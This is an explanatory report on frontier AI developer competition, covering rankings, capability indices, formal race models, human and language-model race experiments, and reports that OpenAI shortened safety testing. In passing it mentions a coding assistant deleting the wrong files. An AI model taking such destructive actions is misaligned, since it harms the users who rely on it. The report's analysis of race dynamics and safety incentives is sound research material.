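# Competition among frontier AI developers and how fast their capabilities spread to rivals

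## The developers, their models and the two claims

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. In December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the top places on most rankings, and a handful of others in the United States and China are close enough behind to count as rivals. Two claims about these companies come up constantly in debates about AI safety. The first is that competition makes each developer release its models sooner and test them less than it would without rivals. This pressure to hurry is usually called "race dynamics". The second is that capabilities reach rivals within weeks of their first appearance anywhere. The spread of a capability from the developer that had it first is usually called "diffusion".

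### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic makes the Claude models. The strongest one available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December it had the highest score of any publicly available model on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparing models over time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on its separate Intelligence Index. Google is closer to these two companies than it was for most of the year. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, just below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place.

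Which developer leads depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, but judged it bad at software engineering.

People usually count Meta and xAI as the other American frontier developers. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index (explained below) at its release in April 2026, when OpenAI's best public model scored 158. xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the first places this autumn.

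The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Moonshot has the strongest claim to be at the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot launched it in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53.

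### From research idea to release

A new model begins with research into a change to the network's structure, data or training method that looks promising on a small scale. The best recent example is the "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. While an idea is still at the research stage, rivals learn of it only if a researcher publishes it, talks about it or changes employer.

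The developer then needs compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than eighty times the roughly 6 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. Data centres are hard to hide, so competitors can often see roughly how much a company is building, but not what it will do with the machines.

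Pretraining uses that compute to make the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend) as the areas of research and investment behind the model, but no rival could rebuild Astra from that list.

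Once training ends, the developer has an internal model, which its own staff may be using but the public cannot buy. A published result is often a rival's first solid information about such a model. In November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that an outside group's research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing. A report like this does not reveal the method, but it shows rivals that such a result is possible, so they can fund work they might otherwise have considered a gamble.

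Testing overlaps with internal use and brings in more outsiders. Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5 before its launch. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference entry on the institute of that name, the institute and the evaluator METR both tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Some developers also announce a model well before they release it. Epoch AI's records show that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it to customers on 16 April 2025, so competitors had almost four months' notice.

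Developers often release models in stages. At launch, GPT-6 Astra would review and patch code but would not write working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI planned to loosen that limit for defenders over the following weeks. As soon as a model is public, a competitor can measure what it does, query it in bulk and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards for queries about distillation, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

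### Open-weight and closed models

All of this assumes a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer can't take the copies back or stop people from training the safeguards out. A rival who downloads the weights has the capability that same day. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the data, the reinforcement-learning tasks or the failed attempts that led up to the final run.

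Some companies publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched the closed and much stronger GPT-5 two days later. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B but offers Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba has released both open and closed models within one generation of Qwen. A closed model can also become open later. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service from 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Still, publishing weights is more common in China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the whole Chinese developer ecosystem as heavily open-weight.

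### Benchmarks and capability indices

Judging whether one developer has matched another requires measuring the models of both. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is useful for only a limited period. It is written to distinguish between the models of its time, and it stops doing so once developers have improved their models enough to score close to full marks. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Neither test can therefore measure much of any improvement in Astra's successors.

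A capability index gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general capability, combines 41 of them. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and estimates all of these together so that the formula

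expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fits the recorded results as well as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope controls how quickly the score climbs beyond that point. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two together, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model can sit on the same scale without having a single test in common.

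The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. At 14 points a year, one point represents about 26 days of progress at the frontier. This matters for any claim about "weeks", because a lag of two or three weeks is less than one point. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.5 was 158, with an uncertainty interval from 155 to 166. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all recent models alike and cancels out when they are compared. The index can distinguish a six-month lag from a one-month lag, but I would not trust it to distinguish a three-week lag from no lag.

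Existing scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole set as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while the October newsletter gives it 166. A single score also hides differences between fields. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 on mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1. Astra had therefore passed Fable in mathematics but had not yet matched it in programming, the most commercially important use of these models.

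Another bias Epoch AI lists is that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and if so, the gap between open and closed models is wider than it looks. High scores also overstate how useful models are in general. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard the institute would expect of an employee.

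### What the public rankings leave out

Every ranking above covers models that outsiders can test. Raschka attaches the necessary warning to his own figures: the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This internal-public gap distorts comparisons in a way that is simple to write down. Suppose developer A reaches a capability on date T_A and holds it back for h_A days before release, and developer B reaches it on T_B and holds it back for h_B days. The true lag is T_B − T_A. Outsiders see the difference between the release dates:

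observed lag = (T_B − T_A) + (h_B − h_A)

If developer A finishes a model in January and tests it until April, while developer B finishes one in March and also releases it in April, they appear tied by release date, although B was two months behind. Release dates therefore understate the lead of a developer that tests for longer than its rivals and overstate the lead of one that rushes its models out.

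Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, and Fable has additional safeguards. The company sells the Fable line to anyone but, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026), reserves the less restricted Mythos line for vetted groups. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5. Their scores for Fable 5 partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety filter passed it about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index. Anthropic tracks its models on a private version of the ECI, but it relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

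### Two contests

"The AI race" can mean companies competing with each other, mostly within the United States, or the United States competing with China. The size of the lead differs between the two. GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 on both of Artificial Analysis's main indices in September, within days of Fable's release. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

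The remedies also differ. A US federal law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once, so none of them has to worry that the others will carry on, but it does not bind Moonshot.

People nevertheless use evidence about one contest to make claims about the other. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Shen quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". That forecast was about two countries, so it doesn't support the idea that OpenAI can reproduce an Anthropic breakthrough in the same time. People also often treat the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as China's lag, because so many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, so openness and nationality need to be measured separately.

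### Why people make the two claims together

Cloutier and colleagues describe the industry as a cycle in which one company completes promising research and moves ahead, then the others work out what it did, reproduce it and catch up. They write that secrets don't last: "It’s just a question of how long it takes."

If rivals can catch up in a few weeks, an extra month of testing could use up a developer's entire lead, which makes skipping it more tempting. Holding back a dangerous model also seems to achieve little when a competitor will soon sell an equivalent. Competition in turn speeds up the spread of capabilities, because companies that feel they are in a race will spend heavily on finding out what the leader did. It takes both claims to conclude that a developer can't be careful alone without risking its lead, and that its caution would do little good anyway.

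Either claim could be true without the other. A company with a year's lead might still cut corners if it thought the reward for finishing first was large enough. Companies that match each other's capabilities within weeks might decide being first is hardly worth the risk.

The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released new models within 72 hours in September 2026. Training a frontier model takes longer than three days, so each company must have had its model ready, or nearly ready, before it saw what the others had. The companies may be timing their launches against one another, which bears on the claim about caution. The releases also show that rivals can have equally capable models at the same time without copying one another, so simultaneous releases alone do not establish that capabilities spread quickly.

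## The argument that competition makes developers less careful

People who think competition makes AI developers less careful do not usually think that reckless people run the companies. Their argument is about incentives, and it would apply even to a company whose staff sincerely wanted to take their time. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer that reaches a capability first gains a large advantage over the others.
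2. Care takes time, or uses people and compute that could have gone into moving faster.
3. Developers can see, or at least guess, how far along their rivals are.
4. When an AI system causes an accident, much of the harm falls on people outside the company that built it.
5. Therefore each developer takes less care than all of them would choose if they could decide together.

"Care" here means testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely effects on society, delaying release until the evidence is good enough, and dropping projects that never reach that standard. This is roughly what Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call responsible development in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They defend the argument but also raise several of the best objections to it.

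### The premises and their weak points

A company that develops a technology first can patent its method or keep it secret, win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and get first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. But followers have advantages too. They can learn from the leader's research without paying for it, see what customers want, and wait until regulators have decided on the rules. Askell and colleagues cite business research arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they accept that going first may not be an advantage in AI. They describe their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first is at least moderately advantageous.

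The pressure to take risks also depends on whether one developer could gain a permanent lead, perhaps because its AI systems had begun building their own successors. If that is possible, being first could be worth an enormous risk. If rivals can always catch up, the competition never ends and losing a month matters less. Some pressure remains even then, especially while several companies are close together. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

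Few people dispute that safety tests take staff and computing power, or that some precautions make the product worse, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that hurrying does harm even if nobody skips a test, because researchers use each generation of AI systems to help with safety research. If new generations arrive twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one, so developers know less about safety by the time they reach any given level of capability.

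The main dispute is over whether developers earn back what they spend on being careful. Optimists hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most trustworthy. There are good reasons to expect some of this. Customers who want safe products will pay less for a dangerous one, or refuse to buy it. An accident damages a company's reputation and can bring lawsuits and burdensome new rules. Employees are another reason, since technology workers have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, and a company short of researchers can't risk driving them away.

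A race to the top depends on people outside the company being able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Customers are poorly placed to do this, since even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision. If customers can't see the difference, they won't pay for it. The developer may also be wrong about how safe its own product is. Liability law could give developers another reason to be careful, but Askell and colleagues found it unsettled who would have to pay when an autonomous system hurts a member of the public. A race to the top therefore seems most likely for faults that customers run into every week, such as a coding assistant deleting the wrong files, and least likely for the rare disasters that no customer has experienced yet, which worry AI safety researchers most.

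The argument assumes that developers can follow each other's progress, which is only partly true. Internal models are hidden, so developers often have to guess, and a company that overestimates its rivals will hurry unnecessarily. The argument can hold without this assumption, because a developer that knows nothing about its rivals may still fear losing to them. The formal model below includes that case.

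Accidents can harm people who didn't buy the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it because other people bear the harm. Microsoft made a similar argument about facial recognition when it asked for a law requiring every company to invest in reducing the risks.

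In the models of Armstrong, of Bueno de Mesquita and of Gan, all described below, developers take more risk than they would choose together, even though a catastrophe hurts every developer, including the one that caused it. The models therefore already account for the objection that developers have reason to be careful because a company that wrecks civilisation loses its own business too.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion follows only for some levels of risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything it has gained with probability p. When the prize is large and close, competition leaves the developers worse off than general caution would only if

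1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, that range runs from 33% to 78%. Below 33%, the developers as a group do better by cutting corners, so a rule enforcing caution would leave them worse off. Above 78%, the safe strategies prevail without a rule. The calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses. If accidents also hurt outsiders, caution becomes worthwhile for society at a lower level of risk.

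### What would change the incentives

Companies that would rather all be careful than all hurry face a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make such problems easier to solve. Companies are more likely to be careful together if they trust one another, if they all gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if they all lose a lot when no one is. It also helps if a careful company loses little when a rival breaks its word, and if the rival gains little by doing so.

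To bring those conditions about, they suggest that companies and others correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward developers that keep to safety standards. Oversight, for instance, builds trust because it makes broken promises easier to spot. They also warn that this style of argument, which treats companies as if they cared only about profit, can help to make that true.

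### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of the race argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

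The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Ability matters more relative to corner-cutting when μ is large, and a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety when μ is small.

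The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the benefit of winning instead of losing is se. On the other side, the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

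s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number comes out above 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the team would have won half the races anyway, and the extra 0.01 risk of disaster in those races lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team can therefore do better by moving away from 0.5. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had chosen full safety.

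When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. Call that lead Δ. The runner-up could overtake by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way would pay slightly less than s − Δ, while letting the leader win pays s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as the leader keeps to

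s = Δ/e

or to full safety if the lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could steal the win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it gets 0.3 from losing, so it doesn't bother. If enmity rises to 1, the same lead supports a safety level of only 0.3.

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. It then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. For teams that know only their own capability, it is

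1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

as long as μ is below en − e + 1. For teams that know everything, it is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

where the last term applies only if μ is larger than e. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
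| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every column, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team wins less often when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, disaster occurs in 3.0% of races with two teams and 1.3% of races with five.

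The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows that taking a risk could decide the race. This result is about knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't contradict the call by Askell and colleagues for more oversight of how companies handle safety. It also depends on each team making only one choice. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, cited in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms adjust their speed as they go, and hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to hold back together.

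Lower enmity also reduces the danger, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how a contract could lower it. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing less painful because the winner keeps less of the prize. If developers pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. For two teams with full information, this cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

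These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of μ or e. The model assumes one race with one winner and leaves out customers and regulators, so it can't produce a race to the top. But it does show that the conclusion follows from the premises even if no team is foolish or indifferent to disaster.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the Armstrong model, a disaster is worth 0, so winning can't leave a team worse off in expectation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows a disaster to be worth less than 0. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is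 more likely to end in catastrophe.

Beyond a certain number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, yet the firms keep racing. In an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −10, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Winning is then worth −2 on average, while losing to a rival is worth −6, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of gaining the 10. A firm that expects somebody to build AGI anyway would therefore rather build it first.

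This is one possible explanation for why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster. A rule that binds everyone would free them from a race they might prefer not to be in. In this model, a credible promise by one firm to be more careful also helps, because its rivals respond by slowing down.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources lower the risk because firms spend enough of them on safety, while above it they raise the risk. Whether the real industry is above or below the critical number depends on the size of the prize and of the danger, and nobody has measured either.

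### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

A developer might race because it wants to win, because it ignores the danger it creates for others, or because it wants its profits sooner. Gan built a model to separate these motives. In the model, several labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake.

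Gan's main result is a hurdle for delay. A racing lab accepts one more month only if the delay lowers the total danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers earlier profits. The prize π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how strongly arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience for profits, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, none could gain on the others and each would count the full danger, so the hurdle would be 0.25% a month.

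Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. The number of labs also matters, as in the other models. The risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four.

The contest's share of the added risk depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

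These numbers depend on assumptions that Gan states openly. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, which largely guarantees that the contest looks important. If the starting risk is 25%, the contest's average share drops to 44%. If it is below about 12%, no strength of contest can make the labs spend half their compute this way. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5% to 10%, although the questions weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. It is safer to conclude that a very fast race needs both forces, so weakening either would slow it considerably.

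Labs in this model have a fixed safety budget of 5% of compute, so competition makes them less careful only by speeding them up. When Gan raised the budget to 25% at every lab, the labs increased their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. The risk still fell, to 54%, but by less than it would have if the labs had not sped up.

### Experiments with people and language models

In all of these models, developers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant acted as a company in a technology race and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player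 did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each one.

The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers faced no risk of a setback, so they kept their small round-by-round earnings.

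Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same as people in the 60% group. A separate gambling task that measured appetite for risk didn't predict how people played. Only the 10% group, which they added later, differed, choosing Unsafe 64% of the time. Many people in the 90% group took more risk than the game rewarded. In a simplified version of the game, the equilibrium strategy at the 90% level is to start Safe and then copy the opponent.

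The result in the paper's title is fragile and came from an exploratory analysis done afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The evidence that people copy their opponents is much stronger. In a simpler version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round.

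A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had seven language models play the same game, with 60 recorded players for each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People varied far more from one another than copies of any one model did.

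Pham and colleagues then ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, with 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who favour them end up in front. For the same reason, it is hard to infer from the human data how position affects players' choices. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position, unless the prompt gave it a different personality.

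It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

Neither experiment included players without a rival, so neither can show that competition itself makes people less careful. The experiments also didn't test what happens when an accident hurts outsiders, because only the player who took a risk could lose anything in a setback. Participants saw their opponent's every move, while companies see only part of what their rivals do. Participants also had no customers, employees or courts to answer to, and a race to the top relies on all three. The tendency to copy a rival's risks is the finding most likely to carry over to companies, but £2 games between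 strangers can't show how strong it would be there.

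## Evidence that rivalry speeds releases and shortens testing

The models and experiments explain why rivals might hurry one another, but only the companies' own conduct can show whether they do. Faster releases alone wouldn't show this, because AI developers have far more money than in 2023 and use their own models to write code, so they would probably release more often even without competitors. More specific evidence would be a company testing a model for less time than planned, or moving a release date after a competitor's announcement. Employees who saw such a decision might also say that competition caused it.

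### How often developers release models

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between consecutive releases across all seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes much of that fall to new entrants, because several companies that each release a model every month or two will together release one almost every week. But individual companies also sped up, with OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly halving their average gap between 2024 and 2025.

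More releases don't necessarily mean more progress, so a stricter count includes only models that beat their developer's previous best. Epoch AI's dataset of release dates and capability scores makes this count possible. The table's first two rows are Segreto's figures, up to mid-July 2026, and the rest come from Epoch AI's scores, up to mid-August.

| Developer and measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
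|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, average days between flagship releases | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic, average days between flagship releases | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI, releases that beat its own best score | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic, releases that beat its own best score | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google, releases that beat its own best score | 3 | 4 | 2 |

OpenAI did not speed up between 2024 and 2025 by the stricter count, which includes only models that scored higher than the developer's previous best. It released more models, but several of them, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, scored lower than its existing o1 model. Anthropic sped up both by this count and in total releases. The change since 2023 is larger. After launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI took almost 13 months to release a model that scored higher. These counts are approximate, since a few models beat the previous best by less than a point.

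The gains between models have also become smaller. OpenAI's average gain with each new best model fell from 3.3 points in 2024 to 2.2 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 4.4 to 3.1. Segreto argues that companies stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them as they were ready, a change they can make only once. That accounts for some of the shorter gaps between releases, although a company may well make the change because it fears looking slow. The acceleration may already have ended. Tunguz, an investor who used Artificial Analysis's catalogue of models, found no upward trend in monthly releases after November 2025.

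Only some of the close competitors have sped up their releases, whereas all of them should have if rivalry were the main cause. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate of major releases and OpenAI had more than doubled its own, while DeepSeek's rate held steady and Google's stayed flat until a burst in spring 2026. SwiftAlerts suggests that the two leaders are getting faster because they use their own coding tools to build the next model, but adds that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curve. Such counts also depend on which models are included. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both count no frontier release from Meta after April 2025, although Epoch AI lists Muse Spark in April 2026.

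Launches can fall close together by chance, even when they look like reactions to one another. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) recorded new models from xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot between 8 and 16 July 2026. If releases came at random, at Segreto's average of one every eight days, about one in twelve would be followed by at least three more within eight days, and a run like July's would start about twice every six months. OpenAI and Anthropic also released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. This is slightly more suggestive of a reaction, because at the two companies' current pace, a same-day release should happen by chance only once every two or three years.

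### Time for testing

The best-known evidence about testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* details the newspaper's account, which relied on eight people familiar with the process. OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4, but some o3 testers had less than a week, which one of them called "a recipe for disaster".

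Other outlets attributed the change to competition, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. The tester who warned of disaster gave a slightly different reason, saying OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because more people wanted it. A company without rivals would also feel some of that pressure, but its customers couldn't switch to a competitor while they waited.

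The comparison between six months and a few days is also uneven, because it sets the whole testing period for one model against the shortest access anyone had to another. The time given to METR, the independent evaluator, is a more consistent measure. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025, and had three weeks for o3 and o4-mini in April. Its time tripled during the period the Financial Times described. METR still considered three weeks short, and warned that more thorough work would probably uncover further capabilities or signs of risk. It also had to test an earlier version of o3, which OpenAI called "basically identical" to the final one.

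o3 was a smaller advance than GPT-4 and may have needed less testing, but the difference does not seem large enough to explain how little time METR had. GPT-4 scored about 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the version of GPT-3.5 released three months after GPT-4, while o3 beat o1 by 4.4. If the need for testing shrinks in proportion to the size of the advance, six months for GPT-4 would correspond to about two months for o3, still far more than METR had. That assumption favors OpenAI, because a small improvement can be the one that makes a model dangerous. A tester quoted by City AM thought OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models improved.

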